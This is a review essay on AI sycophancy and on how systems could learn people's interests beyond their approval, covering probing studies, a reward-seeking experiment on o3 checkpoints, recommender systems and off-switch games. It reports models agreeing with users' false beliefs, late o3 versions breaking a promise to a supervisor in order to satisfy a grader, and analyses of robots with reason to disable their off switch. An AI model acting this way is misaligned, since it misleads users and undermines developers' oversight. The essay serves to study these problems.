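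This is good evidence that models detect errors and that the detection affects their answers. It is weaker evidence for the title's claim, which is about cases where the model agrees with the user. The measurements average over many prompts, and Gemma disagreed with the user in most of them. The averages could look much the same even if the error signal were strong when the model disagreed and missing when it agreed. A direct test would compare the signal's strength in those two groups of prompts.

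Further training changed the models' behaviour much more than it changed the shared heads. Meta made Llama 3.3 70B by updating the post-training of Llama 3.1 70B, and agreement with false beliefs fell from 39% to 3.5%. The number of heads shared between the two top-72 rankings fell only from 57 to 51. When Pandey trained Mistral 7B against sycophancy, the model's sycophancy rate fell from 28% to 2%, but a probe trained on sycophancy could still identify false statements about as well as before. The overlap also appeared in a small base model, so training to predict text can produce it without any feedback. If two models have similar machinery for detecting errors and one agrees with false beliefs ten times as often, detecting an error doesn't determine whether a model will agree with it.

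### Probes that may be reading the reply

Some successful probes may detect sycophantic wording instead of whatever led the model to write it. Genadi and colleagues' examples include the model's second answer. In their sample of a sycophantic reply, that answer opens by telling the user that they are right to object. A probe can easily detect sycophancy from the activations for such a sentence.

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) probed models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters just before the reply began. The models switched to a wrong answer after about 42% of objections to a correct one. The probes were judged by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where the model switched than to a randomly chosen case where it kept its correct answer. A useless probe has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has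 an AUC of 1.

In a pilot with 52 replies, a probe scored 0.81, but its score fell to 0.53 on questions left out of the training. Each reply came with 1,536 activations, and with so many numbers and so few examples, some pattern nearly always separates the two groups. With all the data, the best scores on unseen questions were 0.58 for one model and 0.55 for the other, well below the 0.70 minimum the researchers had set in advance for a usable probe. The same method detected perfectly whether the user had objected at all, so it could find a strong signal where one existed.

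Aamir and Bin Adil's result is mainly a reason to distrust probes tested only on their training examples. They don't conclude that sycophancy has no internal representation. Larger models may have a clearer one, and even in small models it may be in the attention heads, where they didn't look.

Another useful check is to compare a probe, which reads a model's activations, with a program that sees only the text. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) does this for models that reason before answering. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the probe was 15.2 percentage points more accurate than the text-only program, so the activations contained information about the coming agreement with the user that the words didn't show. In a Falcon model, the sycophancy may have been mostly in the wording.

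### Different kinds of agreement

A model that gives in about a fact may not be doing the same thing internally as one that adopts a user's opinion. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) built conversations in which the model first corrects a false claim, and others in which it first stays neutral about an opinion. The user then pushes back, and the model either gives in or doesn't. They trained a probe on each kind of conversation and tested it on both. The table shows the AUC.

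| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

A probe for one kind worked nearly as well on the other in Gemma but much less well in Llama, and steering followed the same pattern. The directions for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. So a developer can't assume that every model has a single internal direction for pleasing the user.

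Pandey found that the directions for opinions and facts were almost unrelated in every model tested, including Gemma 2. The studies used different models and prompts. They also took readings at different times, Pandey before the reply and Baez and colleagues at the end of it. The similarity in Gemma 3 may therefore be partly due to both kinds of conversation ending with the model agreeing.

A model made less sycophantic should still agree when the user is right. Buchan (2026) tested this in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* by presenting Llama 3 8B with both sides of each topic. The model agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. On topics like this, it agreed with the user about 93% of the time, whichever side the user took. It was more consistent on scientific facts, agreeing that the Earth is round but not that it is flat.

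Buchan then steered the model away from agreement, using the difference between its average activations when it agreed and when it disagreed. Sycophantic agreement fell by 89%, but agreement with correct facts also fell, by 14%. A test that used only false statements would have missed the second drop, because the model already rejected nearly all of those statements.

The activations for the two kinds of agreement lay in largely different regions, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with both. Buchan concludes that researchers may be able to read a distinction from a model's activations without being able to use it to control the model.

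The activations may have differed because of the topics, rather than because some agreement was sycophantic and some was warranted. Nearly all the sycophantic topics were matters of taste, such as tea and coffee, while the comparison topics were matters of science. Comparing agreement with true and false claims about the same subject would be a better test, though this model rarely agreed with the plainly false ones. The sycophancy also depended on an instruction to talk like a friend. With a neutral prompt, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5%.

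### Teaching a model that its grader and its users disagree

When a model is trained by reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model guided by the grader behaves just like one guided by users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by teaching models that graders reward something different from what users want.

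They began with questions of style that have no right answer. In Python, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. The researchers generated thousands of fake memos, articles and transcripts about who prefers which. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy on the reverse. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated

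grader gap = share using comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops − share using comprehensions when users want them and the grader wants loops

A model guided entirely by the grader would score 1, one guided entirely by users would score −1, and one that ignored both would score 0. The documents have to mention both the grader and users. If they mentioned only the grader, a model might start using comprehensions because it inferred that users liked them too.

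To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most tests, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, whether it was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it unlikely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

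In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

All the copies had learned from the documents what each party wanted. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, a late version recalled in its reasoning that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then broke its promise because it expected to be graded on whether the code passed its tests. As training went on, the grader's wishes influenced the model's actions more, even when the model could recall that its developers wanted something else.

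The researchers also cite evidence from the activations of a more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These differed between training tasks that were easier and harder to exploit for reward. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned, so the model was relying partly on that representation to earn reward.

The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They don't describe the released model, which also had safety training. The "users" were programmers in general, who wanted a style of code. For a chatbot, though, the grader may be a reward model. A chatbot guided by that grader would be guided by predicted approval, even if it also had information about what would serve the user better.

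### A test for represented interests

Most of these experiments contrast what is true with what the user believes. Truth is a reasonable stand-in for the user's interest when someone asks for the capital of Australia, but a poor one when someone asks whether to end a marriage, or when a tactless truth would do more harm than a gentle one.

Some studies come closer. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite answers to be progressively more or less sycophantic, then looked for internal features that rose steadily with sycophancy. They measured sycophancy partly by how much an answer validated the user, but not by whether it helped the user. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) trains probes on 32,000 pairs of replies to predict which reply people chose, so its probes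 detect approval.

*Social Priors* (2026) asks models what they assume about the user before they reply. A model with antisocial training was more likely than the others to assume that users wanted validation instead of objectivity, but it was no more sycophantic. So a model that says a user wants validation won't necessarily give it. No published probe seems to separate what is in a user's interest from what the user approves of.

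A probe like this would need examples in which users liked answers that were bad for them, and examples in which they disliked answers that were good for them. If 90% of the answers that users liked were good for them, and 90% of those they disliked were bad for them, a probe that detected only approval would still tell good answers from bad ones 90% of the time. With equal numbers of all four cases below, it would be right only half the time.

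| | Good for the user | Bad for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user likes the answer | A runner with a sound knee hears that she can race | A runner with a damaged knee hears that she can race |
| The user dislikes the answer | A runner with a damaged knee hears that she should rest | A runner with a sound knee hears that she should rest |

Each answer appears in both columns, so the probe couldn't succeed using the answer's wording alone. It would need activations that combine the answer with what the runner had said about herself.

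Researchers would also have to decide what counts as good for her, which no probe can determine. They could record her rating immediately and, some months later, the state of her knee, how happy she was and whether she would want the same advice again. These measures correspond roughly to different theories of well-being, and a probe might predict one but not the others. Researchers can't ethically give people advice they expect to be harmful, so they would need to use questions on which experts disagree, or follow up on conversations that people had outside the study.

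Researchers should read the probe before the model replies and test it on subjects it wasn't trained on, such as debt or a quarrel with a sister. The test should include people for whom the usual advice turned out badly. Otherwise the probe might detect only what most people would say is good for someone. If the probe passed, researchers could steer the model along the probe's direction and see whether it became more likely to tell the runner with the damaged knee to rest, without discouraging the one whose knee was sound.

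Højmark and colleagues' method could then show whether interest or approval guides the model. The documents could describe two invented exercise plans for a sore knee. One copy of the model would learn that plan A works better but people give plan B higher ratings, and the other copy would learn the reverse. Then

interest gap = share recommending A when A works better and people prefer B − share recommending A when B works better and people prefer A

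If the first copy recommended A 30% of the time and the second did so 80% of the time, the gap would be −0.5, and approval would influence the recommendations more. Asking the copies directly which plan works better would show whether they had learned this. If they had learned it and still recommended the popular plan, they would be saying what pleases the user despite knowing better. Running the test on versions of a model saved before and after training on people's ratings would show whether that training was responsible.

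## How can a system learn people's interests as well as their reactions?

A test may show that approval guides a model, but it doesn't give the developer anything better to train on. Clicks and ratings are plentiful, but nobody has a record of what turned out to be good for people. Every proposal for solving this problem supplements the reactions with either a new kind of data or an assumption about what the reactions mean.

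### Working backwards from behaviour

Kleinberg et al., who described the smart pantry, suggest comparing behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. Clicking on an article takes less thought than reading it to the end. If a topic gets many clicks but few people finish the articles, the clicks probably overstate how much users value it. If the signals agree, the company has less reason to distrust them.

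This shows where the problem is, but not what users would choose if they weren't acting automatically. Suppose researchers rate behaviours for automaticity from 0 to 10. Users favour posts from their own group by 12 percentage points when they click, which rates 8, and by 4 points when they comment, which rates 4. If the bias falls in a straight line, it reaches −4 points at zero automaticity, so fully deliberate users would favour the other group. If it falls by two thirds with every four steps, it is still about +1.3 points at zero. Both curves fit the two data points exactly. Choosing between them requires a mathematical theory of automatic behaviour, and Kleinberg et al. say that psychology mostly provides only the direction of an effect, such as that haste increases stereotyping. Even the direction can mislead, since some people on X seem to make an effort to reply to posts they object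 to.

A company can also survey a small number of users and use their answers to interpret everyone's behaviour. In Kleinberg et al.'s example, a survey finds that 50-year-old pantry owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes have fewer regrets. The pantry's maker can then apply these findings to owners it never surveyed. It has to assume that people who look alike in the data feel alike about Doritos, so a 50-year-old with no regrets will still get small bags. This method also has the drawbacks of relying on what people say they want.

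Partial corrections can still be useful. People click on search results near the top of the page partly because of that position. Researchers measured this effect by tracking people's eye movements. Search engines improved once engineers corrected for it, although nobody had worked out everything a searcher wanted.

Collecting more behaviour, or giving the system several objectives, doesn't do the same job. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, quotes a simplified formula for how a social media platform might score a post:

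score = P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × expected viewing time − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

The positive terms predict reactions, and the negative ones estimate what kind of post it is. More data would make each estimate more accurate, but no term measures whether the user is glad to have seen the post. The data also don't show whether a share should count ten times as much as a like. The platform can't balance engagement against users' satisfaction the way a navigation program balances a short route against low fuel consumption, because the program has figures for both and the platform has none for satisfaction.

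### Asking people

Brown argues that a recommender that promoted authenticity "could hardly avoid" asking users what they want it to recommend. Authenticity depends partly on acting from desires that you want to have, and clicks and viewing time don't show which desires those are. Someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may enjoy such videos, may consider them a waste of time, or may have stopped scrolling to talk to a spouse.

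Some behaviour does express a meta-preference if people get the opportunity. Brown describes an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. Although nobody paid them to do so, 78% set binding limits and kept them until the final weeks, and average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. An ordinary log contains no such choices, because somebody has to offer people a limit first to find out whether they want one.

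Most users ignore the controls that platforms already provide. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to address this by asking users about their preferences inside the feed. Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. A user might write that they want to see more scientific fun facts and avoid video games. Compass turns each request into a list of matching kinds of video and asks the user about doubtful cases. If the user dislikes a video, it may suggest a new preference. When fewer than 6% of the videos from the last 48 hours match something the user wants more of, Compass searches for such videos in a background tab, watches them and likes them. YouTube's recommender still learns from reactions, but Compass now produces some of those reactions to match the user's stated wishes.

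In a ten-day study, eight people used Compass and seven used a version that left them to update their preferences and adjust the feed themselves. The table shows averages per person.

| Measure | Compass | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
| Times the person refined a preference | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Videos matching a "see more" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Viewing time spent on such videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
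| Rounds of simulated viewing | 21.5 | 5.9 |

One person with the manual version forgot it existed. Compass users felt more in control of their feeds, but they didn't rate their time as significantly better spent. The two groups also saw similar amounts of content they wanted to avoid. With only 15 people, the study could have missed real differences.

The last row of the table suggests that much of the improvement came from automatic steering rather than from reflection. The improvement was also measured against what participants had written, which was mostly about topics such as the history of the Beatles. Barua and colleagues note that people rarely wrote about the pace of their feeds or compulsive use. The prompts appeared beside particular videos, so they may have encouraged people to think about what they were watching rather than whether to watch at all.

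Asking also fails when people don't yet know the answer. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and music with lesbian themes, which she probably wouldn't have requested. Brown suggests that a recommender could describe the pattern it has found and ask whether the user wants more. That would help only if the description was accurate, since users may draw false conclusions about themselves from recommendations that depend on where they live.

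A clear answer is useful only if the system can act on it. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) tested three language models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the requirements of 150 fictional renters in New York, each with a list of 120 real flats. Only 1.8% of the models' recommendations broke a stated requirement, but for 39.0% of the recommendations, the list contained a flat that was cheaper, had a shorter commute and had at least as many bedrooms. The better flat typically cost $900 a month less.

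The models did respond to what renters said mattered most. Replacing a one-sentence preference for a short commute with one for low rent reduced the typical recommended rent by $646 a month. Even then, the recommended flats cost about $606 a month more than the five cheapest that met the renter's requirements, and a more exact instruction made almost no difference. The models included the cheapest suitable flat in 93.7% of answers when there were ten to choose from, but in only 53.5% when there were eighty.

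Some of the more expensive flats may have been sunnier or in better repair, and the 39.0% figure depends heavily on how Lo built the lists. The result for renters who put rent first is harder to dismiss. A program that removed unsuitable flats and sorted the rest by price would have served them better, so the models' mistake wasn't about what the renters wanted. Renters' approval wouldn't correct the mistake, because a renter who never sees the cheaper flat has no reason to complain.

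### Learning while helping

A system could also treat finding out what someone wants as part of its task. In an assistance game, a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function at the start. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced this model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* because in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning the machine only watches the person. They also wanted a machine that, on learning that someone wants coffee, would make them some rather than want coffee for itself.

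When a system shares a person's reward, the person has a reason to teach it. In one example, Harriet can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. She values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that took this as her best choice would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02, but the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The robot should therefore interpret her action differently depending on whether she is teaching or working. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states more generally that the meaning of an action depends on the person's whole policy.

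A system can also benefit from asking people before it acts. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide. They prove that if the person always chooses correctly, letting them decide is at least as good as either of the other options.

The same reasoning applies to the pantry. Suppose it estimates a probability p that a large bag would be good for its owner. A good bag is worth 2, a bad one −2, and no bag 0. If the owner judges correctly with probability c, the expected values are

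order the bag: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

ask the owner: 2pc − 2(1 − p)(1 − c) = 2(p + c − 1)

When p is 0.6 and c is 0.9, ordering is worth 0.4 and asking is worth 1. Asking is better than ordering if c is greater than p, and better than doing nothing if c is greater than 1 − p. So the pantry should ask if the owner is more likely to be right than its own best guess. For example, if the pantry is 99% sure, it should ask only if the owner is right more than 99% of the time.

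This is a sensible rule in some cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the rule depends on an accurate value of c. Suppose the pantry starts with a p of 0.4 and assumes its owner is right 90% of the time, but the owner says yes to every bag offered in the evening. After one yes, Bayes' rule raises the pantry's estimate from 40% to 86%, and after a second to 98%. A pantry with the right model would have learned nothing from either answer and ordered nothing. Starting out uncertain doesn't protect the owner, because a pantry with the wrong model of error treats each lapse as evidence that the bags are good.

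The designer could make the pantry uncertain about the owner's errors as well, but the same answers would then fit both a treat and a lapse. The designer would have to decide in advance which was more likely, and that again requires a normative assumption. Expecting too much error can also hinder learning. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot learning from demonstrations, it did best when it expected a moderately reliable teacher. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, while one that expects perfection can't distinguish between wants that lead to the same best action.

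Later work has made these games larger and more flexible. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies them to a building task with more than 10^400 possible goals, and argues that they remove the incentive to deceive because the assistant's score depends on what the user wants, not on the user's feedback. This is true inside the game, where the designers know the user's goal, but elsewhere the assistant must estimate the goal from what people do, and still needs a model that predicts how they will respond. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the person's preferences to change over time, but it lets the assistant observe the true reward after each round, and a real developer doesn't have that information.

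Assistance games also assume that the person knows the reward function. That is plausible for a preference about staples. But if people can be wrong about what is good for them, a machine that learns perfectly from its owner will learn only what the owner thinks is good for them.

### Judging by long-run effects

A developer could instead wait to see how people fare. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that training on immediate satisfaction ignores what happens to people who use AI for months or years. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI made work more productive at first but gradually eroded expertise, which a rating given in the first week couldn't have captured. They want developers to consider effects on people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of agency.

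When recommender companies found that clicks were misleading, many tried to look further ahead by measuring retention, which is whether users keep coming back. But coming back is only another reaction. Kanwal and Tran describe a randomised study before the 2018 US election in which people who gave up Facebook reported greater well-being, though a retention measure would have counted it as a success if they had stayed.

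Measuring well-being directly avoids this objection but raises practical ones. A person who sleeps badly after a year with a chatbot may have changed jobs or had a baby. Randomly assigning people to different versions of the chatbot would show which version left them better off on average, but not which of a thousand replies made the difference. Developers need roughly that information to adjust a model's answers. The results also arrive late. A company that releases a new model every few months would get one-year results for a model it had already replaced.

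Even with a reliable measure, someone has to decide what it should include. A companion chatbot might make a man less lonely but also less patient with his friends. He might say he is content with this, but the chatbot would have helped form the preferences he was judging by. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that standards of well-being vary between people and cultures, and they don't want to replace immediate preferences with a single idea of long-term welfare. Their proposal therefore supplies a kind of evidence, but its users must still choose the standard of well-being.

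### When a system overrides a choice

A system with its own estimate of someone's interests can act against that person's choices, and there is a serious argument for letting it do so. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) points out that a robot that always follows orders can never do better than the person who gives them. With a perfect model of the person, it would do better by sometimes disobeying.

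Real models leave things out, and the same paper finds that a robot will disobey too often if its model lacks something the person cares about. For example, a pantry might take account of health and cost but not friendship. If its owner orders large bags whenever friends come to play cards, the pantry treats each order as a lapse. It then estimates that the owner is less reliable, and so has less reason to follow the next order. Irrelevant extra features make a robot more obedient instead. The paper therefore recommends giving a robot a more complex model than it seems to need, so that it errs towards obedience.

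A robot's uncertainty about what a person wants gives that person only limited protection against being overridden. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) concludes that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is very certain what they want and knows they are irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people make mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain what they want, though uncertainty alone may not be enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that if the robot could learn what the person wants in another way, it might have reason to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

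Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, show that a developer can easily build an override. They had three language models reorder YouTube's recommendations for 97 people's viewing histories. When instructed only to personalise, two of the models moved more conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who had watched such videos before. This effect shrank greatly when the researchers added an instruction to broaden the selection and demote such videos, and the new order still matched people's interests better than YouTube's own.

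The aim here is partly to protect society, which is a separate justification from the viewer's own good, and some viewers would reject both. Deciding which videos deserve demotion is also hard. When the researchers used a language model to label videos as problematic, human annotators agreed with 62% of the labels and often disagreed with one another. Ghasemian and colleagues call the wording of the instruction a value-laden choice, but leaving the instruction out is also a choice, because a feed has to put something first.

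A pantry is in a better position because it can leave the decision to its owner. If the owner says on Sunday that it should never order large bags, refusing to order one on Tuesday night enforces the owner's decision, much like the limits people set on their phones. Refusing because of the designers' views on diet is harder to defend, at least when the owner is a competent adult. Even the Sunday rule can be wrong if the owner has since changed their mind for a good reason. Delaying any change to the rule by a day would let the owner revise it, but not on the spot to satisfy a craving.

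### Preferences formed in interaction

Kanwal and Tran think it is a mistake to look for the right preferences to serve, because people form many of their preferences while interacting with the system. Asking people what they want can also affect their answer. People are more willing to accept a medical treatment when a doctor tells them its survival rate than when the doctor tells them the equivalent death rate. Brown gives the example of a lawyer who begins to want to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. If this is right, surveys and Compass's prompts partly create the preferences they are meant to measure.

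Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should govern how a system influences people. They treat cravings, practical goals, identities and values as separate layers of preference, and one of their proposed rules limits the conflict that a system may cause between them:

Σ γᵗ × Dₜ ≤ ε, summing over every time t

Here Dₜ measures how much the layers disagree at time t about what to do, γ sets how much later conflict counts, and ε is the most conflict the rule allows. A pantry that keeps offering Doritos to someone who has resolved to eat less will raise D. But D will fall if the owner gives up the resolution, so a pantry could satisfy the rule by wearing its owner down. To exclude such cases, Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, so someone must define manipulation.

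Rules about influence have a practical advantage over attempts to measure interests, because an inspector can often check compliance without knowing what is good for anyone. Brown mentions a leaked Facebook document about detecting when young people felt "stressed" or "useless". A regulator could forbid advertisers to target people in such moods, whatever the product. Penalties on preference shift are harder to justify without that knowledge, since someone must forecast how tastes will change and judge which changes are safe.

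A fair process can still lead to a bad outcome. The runner might hear the arguments on both sides, take a week to decide, and ruin her knee. Those who care most about process may reply that she had the right to make that choice, but a chatbot that could have given her better advice has served her poorly.

Although people construct their preferences, some constructions can still be better than others. Brown accepts that we partly create our deepest desires, but argues that to create ones that will make us happy, we need to know things about ourselves, such as which surroundings suit us and what challenges we enjoy. If a chatbot persuades the runner to take up swimming, it matters both whether it persuaded her honestly and whether swimming is easier on her knee.
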